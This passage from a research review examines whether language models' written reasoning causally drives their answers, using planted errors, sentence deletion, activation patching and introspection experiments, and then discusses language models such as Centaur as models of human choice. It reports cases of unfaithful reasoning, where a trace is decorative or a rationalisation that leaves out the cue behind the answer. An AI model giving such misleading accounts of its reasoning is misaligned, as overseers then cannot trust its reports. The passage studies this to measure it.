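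If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75. On a set of logic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B had an average loss of 84.3. Gemma-2-9B got 99% of the puzzles right but had a loss of −52.5. The correct answer's lead grew by about half when a step was wrong, so the model wasn't relying on the steps as written.

The two studies also had different results for which steps matter most. Jia and Mu found that 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through the trace led to wrong answers, compared with 22.5% of errors three quarters of the way through. Ye and colleagues found the largest effect 70% to 85% of the way through. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Jia and Mu let the model continue reasoning after the error, so an early error could affect more steps. Ye and colleagues measured confidence in the answer directly after the corrupted step, and a late step is more likely to contain something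 close to the answer.

A more general problem with planted errors is that the model might never have written them. Jia and Mu concede that their edits are unnatural, but defend them partly on the grounds that models increasingly have to work with text from elsewhere, such as the output of a search tool. Ye and colleagues filtered out the strangest edits by keeping a corrupted maths trace only if its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, was at most 1.5 times that of the original. For the other tasks, they allowed 3.5 times. A model's reaction to a mild, believable error is better evidence about its ordinary reasoning, but it still isn't the same as its reaction to its own error.

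### Deleting one sentence at a time

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning trace avoids adding strange words to it. Basu and Chakraborty did this with 16 models on up to six tasks each. When models labeled short reviews as positive or negative, deleting one sentence from the trace changed the answer 0.1% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 88.3% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini. They conclude that GPT-5.4's reasoning was decorative and o4-mini's was genuine. They think the difference comes from training models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results.

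The figures for o4-mini are suspicious. When Basu and Chakraborty gave it only one sentence of its trace, it returned to its original answer 1.6% of the time, whereas guessing between the two possible answers would have done so about half the time. Many of its responses to shortened traces probably contained no usable answer and would have been counted as changes. The results for Kimi-K2.5 have a similar problem. Asked to label reviews without reasoning first, it scored 0% in three different formats. A model that merely lacked the ability would still be right about half the time, so these scores don't prove Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that Kimi-K2.5 can't do the task without a trace.

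The company behind Grok-4 hasn't disclosed whether it used reinforcement learning for the model's reasoning mode. Basu and Chakraborty classed the model as not trained this way from its behaviour in their tests, so that behaviour can't also be evidence that the training makes the difference.

The low figures are also ambiguous because a model can use a sentence it doesn't need. Suppose a trace includes two remarks, that a reviewer calls a film slow and that the tone is scathing. If either remark is enough for a negative label, deleting just one won't change the answer, even if the model uses both.

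Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for GPT-5.4. They calculate that a rate of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which is absurd for such a simple task. But their calculation gives a maximum, not a minimum. Two routes are enough to reduce the rate to zero, as the slow film example shows.

Researchers can tell a redundant reasoning step from an unused one by deleting every sentence that carries the same information, or by comparing the model's answers with and without a reasoning trace. Deleting a single sentence changed only 3.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers on school maths, but its accuracy was 55 percentage points higher when it reasoned first, so the trace as a whole evidently affected its answers. On the reviews, reasoning lowered its accuracy by one point, so the model may not have used the trace there.

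### How a correct step can have no effect

A trace can be correct at every step and lead to the right answer without having any part in producing it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, demonstrated this with very small models that they trained from scratch on two million sums. Each example had a problem, one step of working and an answer:

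2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 because the sums use only the numbers from 0 to 96 and wrap around, so −1 becomes 96. A model could learn to get the answer from the working, 18 − 19, or directly from the problem, 2 × 9 − 19. When the working is correct, both methods give the same answer, just as expected value and the priority heuristic both favoured gamble B when its top prize was $60.

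The researcher can tell the two methods apart by changing 18 to 30 in the working. After this intervention, a model that uses the working will answer 11, and a model that skips it will still answer 96.

Wang and colleagues found that models trained on correct examples used the working, although nothing in the data required it. The researchers suggest that training favours the simpler rule, since reaching the answer takes one operation from the working and two from the problem. They then replaced some of the numbers in the training examples with random ones, and models learned to skip the working when it was wrong too often.

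In one experiment, 1% of the problems and 10% of the reasoning steps contained errors. The model first learned to rely on the reasoning steps. Later, it became uncertain whenever a step conflicted with the problem, and by the end of training it mostly ignored the steps. Real training data also contain flawed reasoning, so something similar could happen in large models. But the models tested had only three layers and one reasoning step, and they learned only by predicting the next token. The result shows that a correct reasoning step can go unused, but it doesn't show that this is common.

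### Copying a step from one run into another

A third kind of test changes the model's internal states. As a model reads or writes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another and see what changes.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used this method on puzzles about invented names. Suppose a puzzle includes these facts: the teacher of Blick is Grunkum, the owner of Grunkum is Fosp, and the owner of Tarvel is Menno. The model has to name the owner of Blick's teacher, writing down each step. The test then works as follows:

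1. Run the model on the puzzle. It writes "Grunkum" as the first step and answers "Fosp".
2. Change one fact, so that Blick's teacher is Tarvel, and run the model again. It now writes "Tarvel" as the first step.
3. Return to the original puzzle, and replace the activations at "Grunkum" with those from "Tarvel".
4. Let the model continue, and see if it answers "Menno".

This design is strong because it predicts a specific answer, "Menno". Any damage to a network can make it give a wrong answer, but random damage is unlikely to produce that one. The replacement activations also come from a step the model itself wrote, though they conflict with the word still on the page.

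The puzzles took two to six steps. In Qwen3-4B, patching a step produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for patching the same activations into a random place in the trace. To estimate an upper limit, the researchers patched the underlying fact in the prompt and let the model write a new trace, which produced the predicted answer 83% of the time. The written steps therefore accounted for most of the effect the method could detect.

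Editing the text of the same steps worked more often, in 88.2% of cases. The gap was largest in the two-step puzzles, at 20.2 percentage points, and fell to 6.6 points in the six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the steps, since inconsistencies in the edited trace may themselves affect the answer.

Patching may also understate the dependence. An edited word affects every layer of the network, but the patch replaced the activations at one layer and left activations at earlier layers unchanged, so the model might still have been able to recover the original name. Text editing did better than the supposed upper limit of 83%, which suggests that some of the gap comes from the limits of patching.

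A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its written steps. Patching worked in 68.4% of cases in its two-step puzzles but only 29.7% in its six-step ones. The steps mattered less in the harder puzzles, which is the opposite of what Jia and Mu found, but the two studies used different measures. Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer, and a model can go wrong in many ways on a hard puzzle. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted only the predicted answer, which requires the model to complete the remaining steps correctly after the patch.

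### Following a choice through the trace

Most of these tests use questions with a correct answer. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) studied choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher score whatever the other player does, but both score lower if both defect than if both cooperate. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played 250 games of 30 rounds, each against an opponent with one of five fixed strategies.

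The researchers stopped the trace after each sentence and measured how likely the model was to attribute each strategy to its opponent, and how likely it was to defect. The probabilities for the opponent's strategy typically settled 29% of the way through the trace when the opponent always defected, and 88% of the way through when it copied the model's previous move. The probability of defecting typically settled only 98% of the way through, so the model had not fixed its choice before it began to write.

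Changes in the strategy probabilities also predicted later changes in the probability of defecting better than changes in the probability of defecting predicted later changes in the strategy probabilities. This fits an account in which the model identifies its opponent and then picks a move, but the order of events isn't enough to establish it, because some earlier process could be driving both, as with people who look at a snack before choosing it. Das and Dube also deleted single sentences and found that this changed the sentences that followed, which is better evidence that the text itself matters.

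Some ideas that might have affected the choice appeared late in the trace or not at all. The researchers used a method that translates activations into words and found "exploit" among the top candidates 605 tokens before the model wrote it. Detecting the word doesn't show that it influenced the move. Testing that would require removing it from the activations and seeing whether the model played differently.

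### Why the tests can disagree

A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another because the tests examine different causal links. Suppose the remark about the professor leads a model to write an argument for option C that never mentions the professor, and the model then bases its answer on that argument. The trace would pass the editing test, because planting an error in the argument would change the answer, but it would fail the cue test. Both results would be correct, because the argument helped to produce the answer but is still a rationalisation that omits the reason the model argued for C.

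When a model does an easy sum, it might work out the answer internally and write down the same steps it used. Changing the written steps would then not change the answer, even though they describe the calculation accurately. Jia and Mu say that their method tests whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, not whether that reasoning describes the model's internal computation.

Similar internal states are not enough to show a causal role either. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations behind a model's answer when it had written a trace and when it had not. The study used a tool that splits activations into features, each ideally standing for one concept. The two sets of features generally overlapped a good deal. Removing the shared features made the answer less likely, so the answer depended on them.

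However, the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of this effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a case study, some of the features that mattered to the answer didn't appear in the written trace. A researcher who measured only how similar the two runs were, or only what the trace mentioned, would have learned little about which concepts produced the answer.

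### Training in preferences that researchers already know

Researchers can create the cause of a model's answer instead of looking for it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imagined agents. One agent, Macbeth, was choosing a flat, and others were choosing products such as refrigerators. Each agent had five randomly chosen weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as size or ceiling height. Each model saw 50 of each agent's choices but never the weights.

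The researchers then had the model make 50 new choices for each agent and estimated the weights that best explained them (the learned weights). In separate conversations, they showed the model pairs of options and asked how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without letting it state a choice, so it couldn't infer the weights from its decisions.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
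|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers set and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights and the fine-tuned model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct reports for half of the agents and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

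In their human experiment, Morris and colleagues could judge people's reports only against weights fitted to their choices. In the language model experiment, the researchers had set the weights themselves, so they could also compare the fitted weights with the true ones. The close match shows both that the model had learned the preferences and that the fitting worked. Random weights also rule out general knowledge as an explanation for accurate reports, because Macbeth was as likely to want a small flat with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. The original model's reports, which serve the same purpose as those of Nisbett and Wilson's observers, were almost useless as guesses.

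A correlation of 0.54 is modest, since it means that differences in the learned weights account for about 29% of the variation in the reports. After the models are trained in reporting, they account for about 55%.

Plunkett and colleagues also tested 100 new agents whose preferences they hadn't trained into the model, so it chose as it ordinarily would. Training in reporting raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. They take this as evidence that the model became better at describing its decisions in general. But common sense is a good guide to ordinary preferences, and the model might just have learned to state common preferences on the right scale. Asking a different model to guess the weights would show how well common sense alone predicts them.

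These experiments measure what a model can report when asked, whereas the tests of traces usually measure what it mentions unprompted. A model might leave a cue's effect out of its trace even if it could report that effect when asked. Plunkett and colleagues leave open how the reports came to be accurate. The model might detect the weights it uses, or training on the choices might have separately taught it to give matching reports.

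There is some evidence that training a model to behave in a certain way can also teach it to predict that behavior. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses with randomly chosen words. The model also learned to name the right word when asked what its first word would be, although it had never seen that question in training. It could choose only among the 50 words used in training, and it might have linked the word to the prompt without examining how it produces a response.

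### Whether the choice and the report share a cause

In a follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (October 2026) looked inside newer models to see where the reports come from. They trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on the choices of 100 characters. All of the models learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the weights accurately.

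Even that model learned to choose long before it could accurately report how it chose. In the version the researchers studied most closely, after 1,000 steps of training, the learned weights correlated at 0.82 with the weights the researchers had set, but at only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers had never trained the model to report, so learning to choose can eventually produce accurate reports, but it doesn't do so automatically.

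They then trained small add-ons to the early and late versions, each for one new character. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in accuracy, which left 32 add-ons that gave accurate reports and 32 that did not. All 64 chose well. For each add-on, they estimated how much every part contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate add-ons and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no similarity.

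To check these estimates by intervention, the researchers switched off all but the parts that mattered most for one task, then used the other task to test the add-on. The accurate add-ons needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect, which is good evidence that their choices and reports shared more of the same parts.

The late version also had three times as much training, which might have increased the sharing for reasons unrelated to accurate reports. Another experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers suspected that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference in layers early enough for later layers to put it into words, so they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model. The model reported its weights markedly more accurately than when they trained later layers too, and a separate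 check showed that training fewer parameters did not fully explain the improvement.

The measure can't yet show whether an individual report is trustworthy, because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate add-on with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reports the right weights through a process unconnected to its choices. The experiment also used simple preferences over five attributes, for which the researchers knew the right answers.

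Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, would require more than a shared cause to call a report introspection. In their strong sense, the report must depend on internal information that an outsider couldn't get from the input, and the model must also represent its internal states as its own. They re-examined a study in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did just as well, so the models could have made their predictions without private information.

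Singh and colleagues re-examined a 2025 finding that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers had altered their activations. They added a condition that used an unusual prompt to push a model towards a concept without altering its activations. The four models they tested often misidentified this as tampering, so the models may have been detecting that something was unusual, not that someone had altered their activations.

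That objection matters less if the aim is only to explain a decision. A report can be useful without self-monitoring if it depends on the same thing as the choice. Researchers could test this by training the model further to change a single weight, such as the one Macbeth gives to ceiling height. If his choices changed accordingly, the reported weight for ceiling height should change too, and the other four reported weights should stay the same.

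## Models of human choice built with language models

Plunkett and colleagues could set the preferences in their experiments because the agents were imaginary. Researchers also use language models to study the choices of real people, whose preferences nobody knows in advance. Some researchers train a language model to predict what a person will choose next. Others have a language model write theories as short computer programs, which researchers can read and test.

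### Training a network on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, the best-known network of this kind, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and what happened next. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict the key presses. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

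Each model's score was its negative log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to people's actual responses, with the sign reversed. Lower scores are better. A model that gives two options an equal chance scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
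| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The first row covers people the researchers left out of the training data. Centaur typically gave their responses a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models, and it predicted the responses better than those models in all but one experiment.

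The other rows cover tasks that differed from those in training. The new story, for example, replaced spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur's lead over the specialised model in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because that model's score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 from giving each of the three machines an equal chance. Centaur also beat Llama's stronger score of 0.62.

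The logic problems came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers to each question. If people also chose among five answers here, a model that gave each answer equal probability would score 1.61. In that case, fine-tuning on human choices improved Llama's predictions but did not make them better than guessing.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, by Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet, describes fourteen models smaller than Centaur that they trained on the same data. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could predict new people's choices in familiar experiments as accurately as Centaur, so Centaur's size does not explain its accuracy there. But on 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the fourteen beat the best model with no training on human choices. Researchers can therefore trust such a network's estimates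 of how predictable people are only for the kinds of experiment it was trained on.

### Letting Centaur choose for itself

In these tests, Centaur predicted each choice from a record of what the person had already done. A harder test is to have it complete a whole session, using its own earlier choices as the record. Wilson and Collins recommend this check for any model that performs best in a comparison.

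Binz and colleagues ran Centaur alone in three tasks. In one, the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine is more useful with six, because people can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and they explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur's choices in the horizon task were quite unlike people's. The number of free choices didn't affect Centaur the way it affects people, and Centaur's choices didn't improve over a game the way people's do. Both findings could be correct, because two players can earn the same total with different patterns of choice. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur was less accurate than people and too often stuck with a rule that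 no longer worked.

In another of the three tasks, participants watched economic games and predicted the players' moves. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of human players' moves but only 35% of an artificial player's. People had also found the artificial player harder to predict. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up something important about human cognition. The result shows that Centaur doesn't predict every regular pattern equally well. But a network trained on human choices would probably predict human players better than artificial ones, however it worked inside.

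### Taking away the task

People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a network might predict them well without using the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur could outperform specialised models even when it was given a person's earlier choices but not the task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tried three changes on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best:

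- **No instructions:** they deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- **Choices only:** they deleted everything except the keys the person had pressed.
- **Misleading instructions:** they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions or with misleading ones, and on two of the four when given only the choices. Each change made its predictions worse, so it used some of the information that the changes removed. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

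The misleading instructions are weak evidence for this conclusion. Centaur is meant to predict what a person did, and the people in these records never saw the order to answer J. If a record shows someone pressing other keys, a good predictor should infer that this person is ignoring the order. A fairer test would give real people the misleading instructions and check whether Centaur predicts how they respond.

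Oh and Gobet removed information in stages, using eight of their own models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance remained:

information kept = (chance score − score after removal) ÷ (chance score − original score)

With two options, the chance score is 0.693. If removing the instructions worsens a model's score from 0.443 to 0.483, its improvement over chance falls from 0.25 to 0.21, so it keeps 0.21 ÷ 0.25 = 84% of the information.

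| What the model could read | Average information kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Choices, with vague words in place of what people saw and the results | −12% |
| Choices and a minimal list of possible responses | −26% |

These models needed information about what people had seen and what had happened after each choice. Earlier choices alone were not enough on average, although they may be enough in some tasks, including some that the critics examined. The critics also asked whether Centaur still beat specialised models, whereas Oh and Gobet asked whether their models still beat chance.

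The negative figures probably exaggerate how much the models depended on this information. A model that had only lost information could still score 0% by giving every option an equal chance. These models scored lower, perhaps because the altered text was unlike anything in their training data. Training a new network on the altered records would give a better estimate of how well earlier choices alone predict the next one.

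Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. The predictions hardly changed in a task where each trial is independent, but they changed a good deal in one where each offer depends on the person's last answer. A model that only continued sequences of key presses would be unlikely to show this difference. The tests are evidence against the idea that such networks ignore the task, but they don't show that a network uses the information the way a person does.

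### Response times and brain activity

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with process data, in this case response times. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when they are less certain which response to make. For nearly four million responses, the researchers measured Centaur's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its predictions across the options, and used this to predict response times. The resulting statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 77% using the specialised models' predictions and 75% using Llama's. Part of each percentage comes from differences between groups in the data, such as slower and faster people, rather than from the models' uncertainty.

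This result shows that people tend to respond slowly where Centaur is uncertain. Many theories of choice predict this, because people usually take longer to choose between options that are close in value. Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur takes the same time to respond whether the choice is easy or hard, and that it doesn't specify how long any mental step should last.

The brain data came from 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a learning task. The researchers predicted activity in each brain region from Centaur's activations, and these predictions were consistently better than those based on Llama's. In a separate experiment where people read sentences in a scanner, fine-tuning improved the predictions by only 0.007 on a correlation scale, and the improvement was not statistically significant in any single layer of the network.

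A network can predict brain activity because both respond to the same things, such as whether the last choice earned a reward. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) found that language models with no training on the learning task could also match brain activity well. Given a description of the task's structure, such models predicted people's choices about as accurately as Centaur in some cases. A model can therefore match brain activity without what Centaur learned from human choices, and without following the steps people follow.

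An intervention would provide stronger evidence because it would test a particular claim about learning rather than a general resemblance between Centaur and people. If some part of the network seems to represent the last reward, researchers could alter that part and see whether Centaur's next choice changes as a theory of learning predicts. They could then change the reward for real people and compare the results.

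### The objection that Centaur has no theory

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur with simple changes to experiments. According to a *Science* news story that Kritik Bakis reposted as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. Bowers also said it could be prompted to respond in one millisecond, which no human could do.

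Centaur's training data included experiments on recalling digits, but presumably none used lists anywhere near 256 digits long. A theory in which memory holds only a few items would predict, without any example, that people fail to recall a list of that length. Centaur had learned how people respond to the lists they usually receive, but not what limits their recall.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that even a version of Centaur that passed these tests might not teach psychologists anything. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as a mechanical one but works differently inside.

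Orr and colleagues make a related argument about what a theory rules out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or old events better than recent ones. A network like Centaur could learn either pattern if its training data contained it. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial player doesn't answer this objection, because that failure may reflect its training rather than a limit on what it could learn.

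They also point out that Centaur and the participants often did different tasks. People may have seen pictures under time pressure, while Centaur read a description of the pictures. Nobody had given people the text versions to see whether they would respond the same way.

Binz and colleagues anticipated some of these criticisms. In their paper, they present the tests in which Centaur runs alone as tests it could have failed, and they leave turning it into a unified theory of cognition to future research. According to Orr and colleagues, an earlier draft included the claim that Centaur was already the first unified model of cognition. Binz and colleagues had not responded to Live Science's questions about a later critical study by the time it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

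No person appears in more than one experiment in the original data, so Centaur could not learn how someone's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trained a network on pairs of tasks done by the same person. In all four comparisons it reports, the network predicted people's choices better with their real record from the other task than with a shuffled one. This suggests that the network learned some stable differences between people, but it does not show whether those differences lie in their preferences, their methods or something simpler, such as how often they repeat a choice.

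### Using predictions to improve a theory

Centaur's creators used it to improve a theory in a case study, which is their best answer to the charge that it explains nothing. People had chosen between two products after seeing which of four experts liked each one. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time.

The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices. One of its answers was that people pick the product that more experts like and, in a tie, follow the best expert. The researchers turned this into a formal model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is similar to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Lower scores are better. The model scored 181.7, which was better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur's 72.5.

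They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In all of them, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. For example, they chose a product that only the first and fourth experts liked over one that every expert except the first liked. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two heuristics. One counts the positive ratings, and the other follows the best expert who rates the products differently. The blended model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and people can read it.

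Centaur was useful here because it showed where the simpler model went wrong. But the researchers also concluded that people combine heuristics instead of weighing and adding the ratings, and the choices may not support that. Following the best expert gives the same choices as adding up ratings with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Counting gives every expert a weight of 1. If the blend is an equal average of these scores, it is itself a weighted sum:

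score = 4.5 × expert 1 + 2.5 × expert 2 + 1.5 × expert 3 + 1 × expert 4

In the example, the product that people chose scores 5.5 and the other scores 5. Someone who weighed the experts this unequally would make the same choices without using either heuristic. Mouselab might help distinguish weighing from the use of a heuristic, since a person who follows the best expert does not need to open the other boxes when that expert prefers one product.

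### A loop that writes candidate theories

Instead of asking for one explanation, researchers can have a language model write many theories and keep improving the best. Rmus and colleagues and Castro and colleagues both published loops of this kind in 2025. The version by Rmus and colleagues, called GeCCo, works roughly like this:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and some of the choices, and writes several possible models as computer code.
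2. Software fits each model's parameters to the data.
3. The researchers' program scores the models on choices that the language model hasn't seen.
4. The best model goes back into the prompt, and the language model tries to write one with a different structure that does better.

Oh and Gobet report that the programs GeCCo generated predicted choices at least as well as Centaur and the best models written by people. Researchers can read the calculations in these programs, unlike those in Centaur, so they can work out what each program rules out and design an experiment to test it.

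A readable program may still describe the wrong steps. For example, expected value and the priority heuristic are both easy to read, and they make the same predictions for many gambles. A loop also tries many programs, so some will fit well by luck. A recovery test of the whole loop would show how often this happens.

### Adding people's spoken thoughts

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tried to narrow the range of possible programs by adding what people said while deciding. In their data, 72 people thought aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles based on Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems. The researchers ran the loop separately for each person, both with choices alone and with choices and spoken thoughts. They used Llama 3.1 to write the programs and scored them on ten choices not in its prompt.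 They repeated this ten times in each condition and kept the program with the best BIC.

Spoken thoughts led to a better score for 43 of the 72 people (59.7%). If the thoughts made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in eight. But the average improvement was statistically reliable, so the people whose scores improved must have gained more than the others lost.

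The scores come from very little data. For ten choices between two options, guessing gives a BIC of 13.9, and each parameter adds 2.3. Removing one parameter therefore improves the score as much as raising the predicted probability of each observed choice from 50% to 56%. Some of the improvement could come from the programs becoming simpler rather than more accurate.

The ten choices were also used in selecting the winning program, both within each loop and across the ten repetitions, which gives programs that fit them by luck more chances to win. Both conditions used this selection, but if spoken thoughts made the language model's proposals more varied, the luckiest proposals in that condition would tend to score higher. A final set of choices not used for selection would make the comparison fairer, although 19 choices leave little room for one.

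The improvement in prediction may well be real, because spoken thoughts can reveal what someone wants. If a person says "I'd rather be safe", the language model can reasonably write a program that avoids risk. But the remark does not show whether the person multiplies prizes by probabilities, compares minimum gains or does something else.

### How often would the mechanism change anyway?

Xie and colleagues also sorted the winning programs by the structure of their code. Apart from a few that didn't fit anywhere, they fell into three families:

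- **Integrated utility:** the program combines the prizes and probabilities of each gamble into a value before comparing the gambles.
- **Explicit comparator:** it calculates values and works directly with the difference between them.
- **Rule-based:** it applies conditional rules before reaching a choice.

Adding spoken thoughts changed the family of the winning program for 69.4% of people. Integrated utility replaced over half of the explicit comparators. The researchers concluded that spoken thoughts can help identify mechanisms that choices alone can't reveal.

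Drawing that conclusion requires knowing how often the family would change between two runs on choices alone. If the three families were equally common and each run landed in one at random, two runs would disagree 67% of the time, almost the same as the figure Xie and colleagues found. If the families made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the programs in each run, the figure would be 62%. The loop is unlikely to be entirely random, but the study doesn't report how consistent it was.

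The researchers could test this using the ten repetitions for each person. They could split the runs on choices alone into two groups of five, take the best program from each group, and count how often the two programs belong to different families, then do the same for the runs with spoken thoughts. If the families differed much less often within a condition than between the two conditions, the thoughts would be responsible for some of the change.

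Researchers could also give the language model another person's spoken thoughts. If the programs changed just as much, the cause might be the extra text or general talk about gambles, rather than what the original person said.

A change of family doesn't always mean a change of mechanism either. Many models turn the values of two gambles, U₁ and U₂, into a probability of choosing the first one:

e^U₁ ÷ (e^U₁ + e^U₂) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(U₁ − U₂))

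The left side uses each value separately, and the right side starts with their difference. If the values are 2 and 1, both sides give 73%. The two sides always agree, so no set of choices could tell them apart. Xie and colleagues describe the changes they found as more than superficial differences in code, but they would need to compare the programs' predictions for new gambles to show this.

Their study used spoken thoughts to write the programs but judged the programs only by how well they predicted choices, so it has no separate evidence that people follow the programs' steps. Ericsson and Simon's work gives some reason to trust what people say while thinking aloud, so the researchers could hold out some of the spoken thoughts to test the programs. For example, if a person decides by adding up weighted prizes, as a program might, they should sometimes mention the totals. If their held-out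 remarks mention only minimum gains, the program is probably wrong about the steps, however well it predicts their choices.

### Comparing a model's reasoning with human difficulty

Reasoning models offer another possible link to human thought, because researchers can measure how much a model writes before it answers. If it writes more for problems that people solve slowly or find difficult, its reasoning might seem similar to theirs.

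*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on questions about everyday situations. One question was whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder after Ali turns on the stove. The answer is colder, but people and models often get it wrong. People were right 71% of the time overall. Across question types, their accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly one small model, Gemma 4 12B, favoured the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces also helped predict which questions people would get right.

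Studdiford and Lupyan altered some of the models' artificial neurons to find out why the models resembled people. The resemblance depended more on neurons that responded to the particular contents of a question than on those that responded to its abstract structure. Studdiford and Lupyan concluded that people also rely heavily on pattern matching. Their experiment is good evidence about the models, but they did not intervene on people, who might make the same mistakes for another reason, such as assuming that anyone who turns on a stove must be heating the soup.

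The length of a trace is also a poor measure of how much useful thinking it contains. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models pressed buttons to gather evidence about which of four most often produced a red light, then gave an answer. Longer reasoning reduced the models' losses from poor use of the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from poor choices of button by only 3.0 points. Yet one model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing buttons, where longer reasoning helped less, and only 2,000 to 5,000 when deciding on its answer.

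If the length of a model's reasoning matches people's response times or errors, that shows that similar problems are hard for both. The model and people could still solve those problems differently, because a problem with more numbers, for instance, takes longer under almost any method. Decision times were weak evidence for the priority heuristic for the same reason.

Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing questions that people get right equally often but that require different numbers of steps under a particular theory. They could also limit how much the model writes and give people a deadline. If the model and people then made the same new mistakes, and the theory had predicted them, this would be much stronger evidence of similar steps than a correlation between the model's token counts and people's response times.

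## Explanations of human choices written by language models

Researchers can run a computer program and check its predictions, but many explanations of decisions are ordinary sentences, such as "people avoid the gamble because they hate losing." A language model can write a sentence like that for any choice. One way to make such sentences more than plausible is to train a model to write its reasoning before predicting a choice, and to reward it when the prediction is accurate.

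### Rewarding accurate predictions

Zhu, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 13,000 problems in which people had chosen between gambles. In one problem, the options were $27 for sure, or $25 with probability 0.9 and $92 with probability 0.1. The model had to write out its reasoning and then predict what share of people took each option. Training worked like this:

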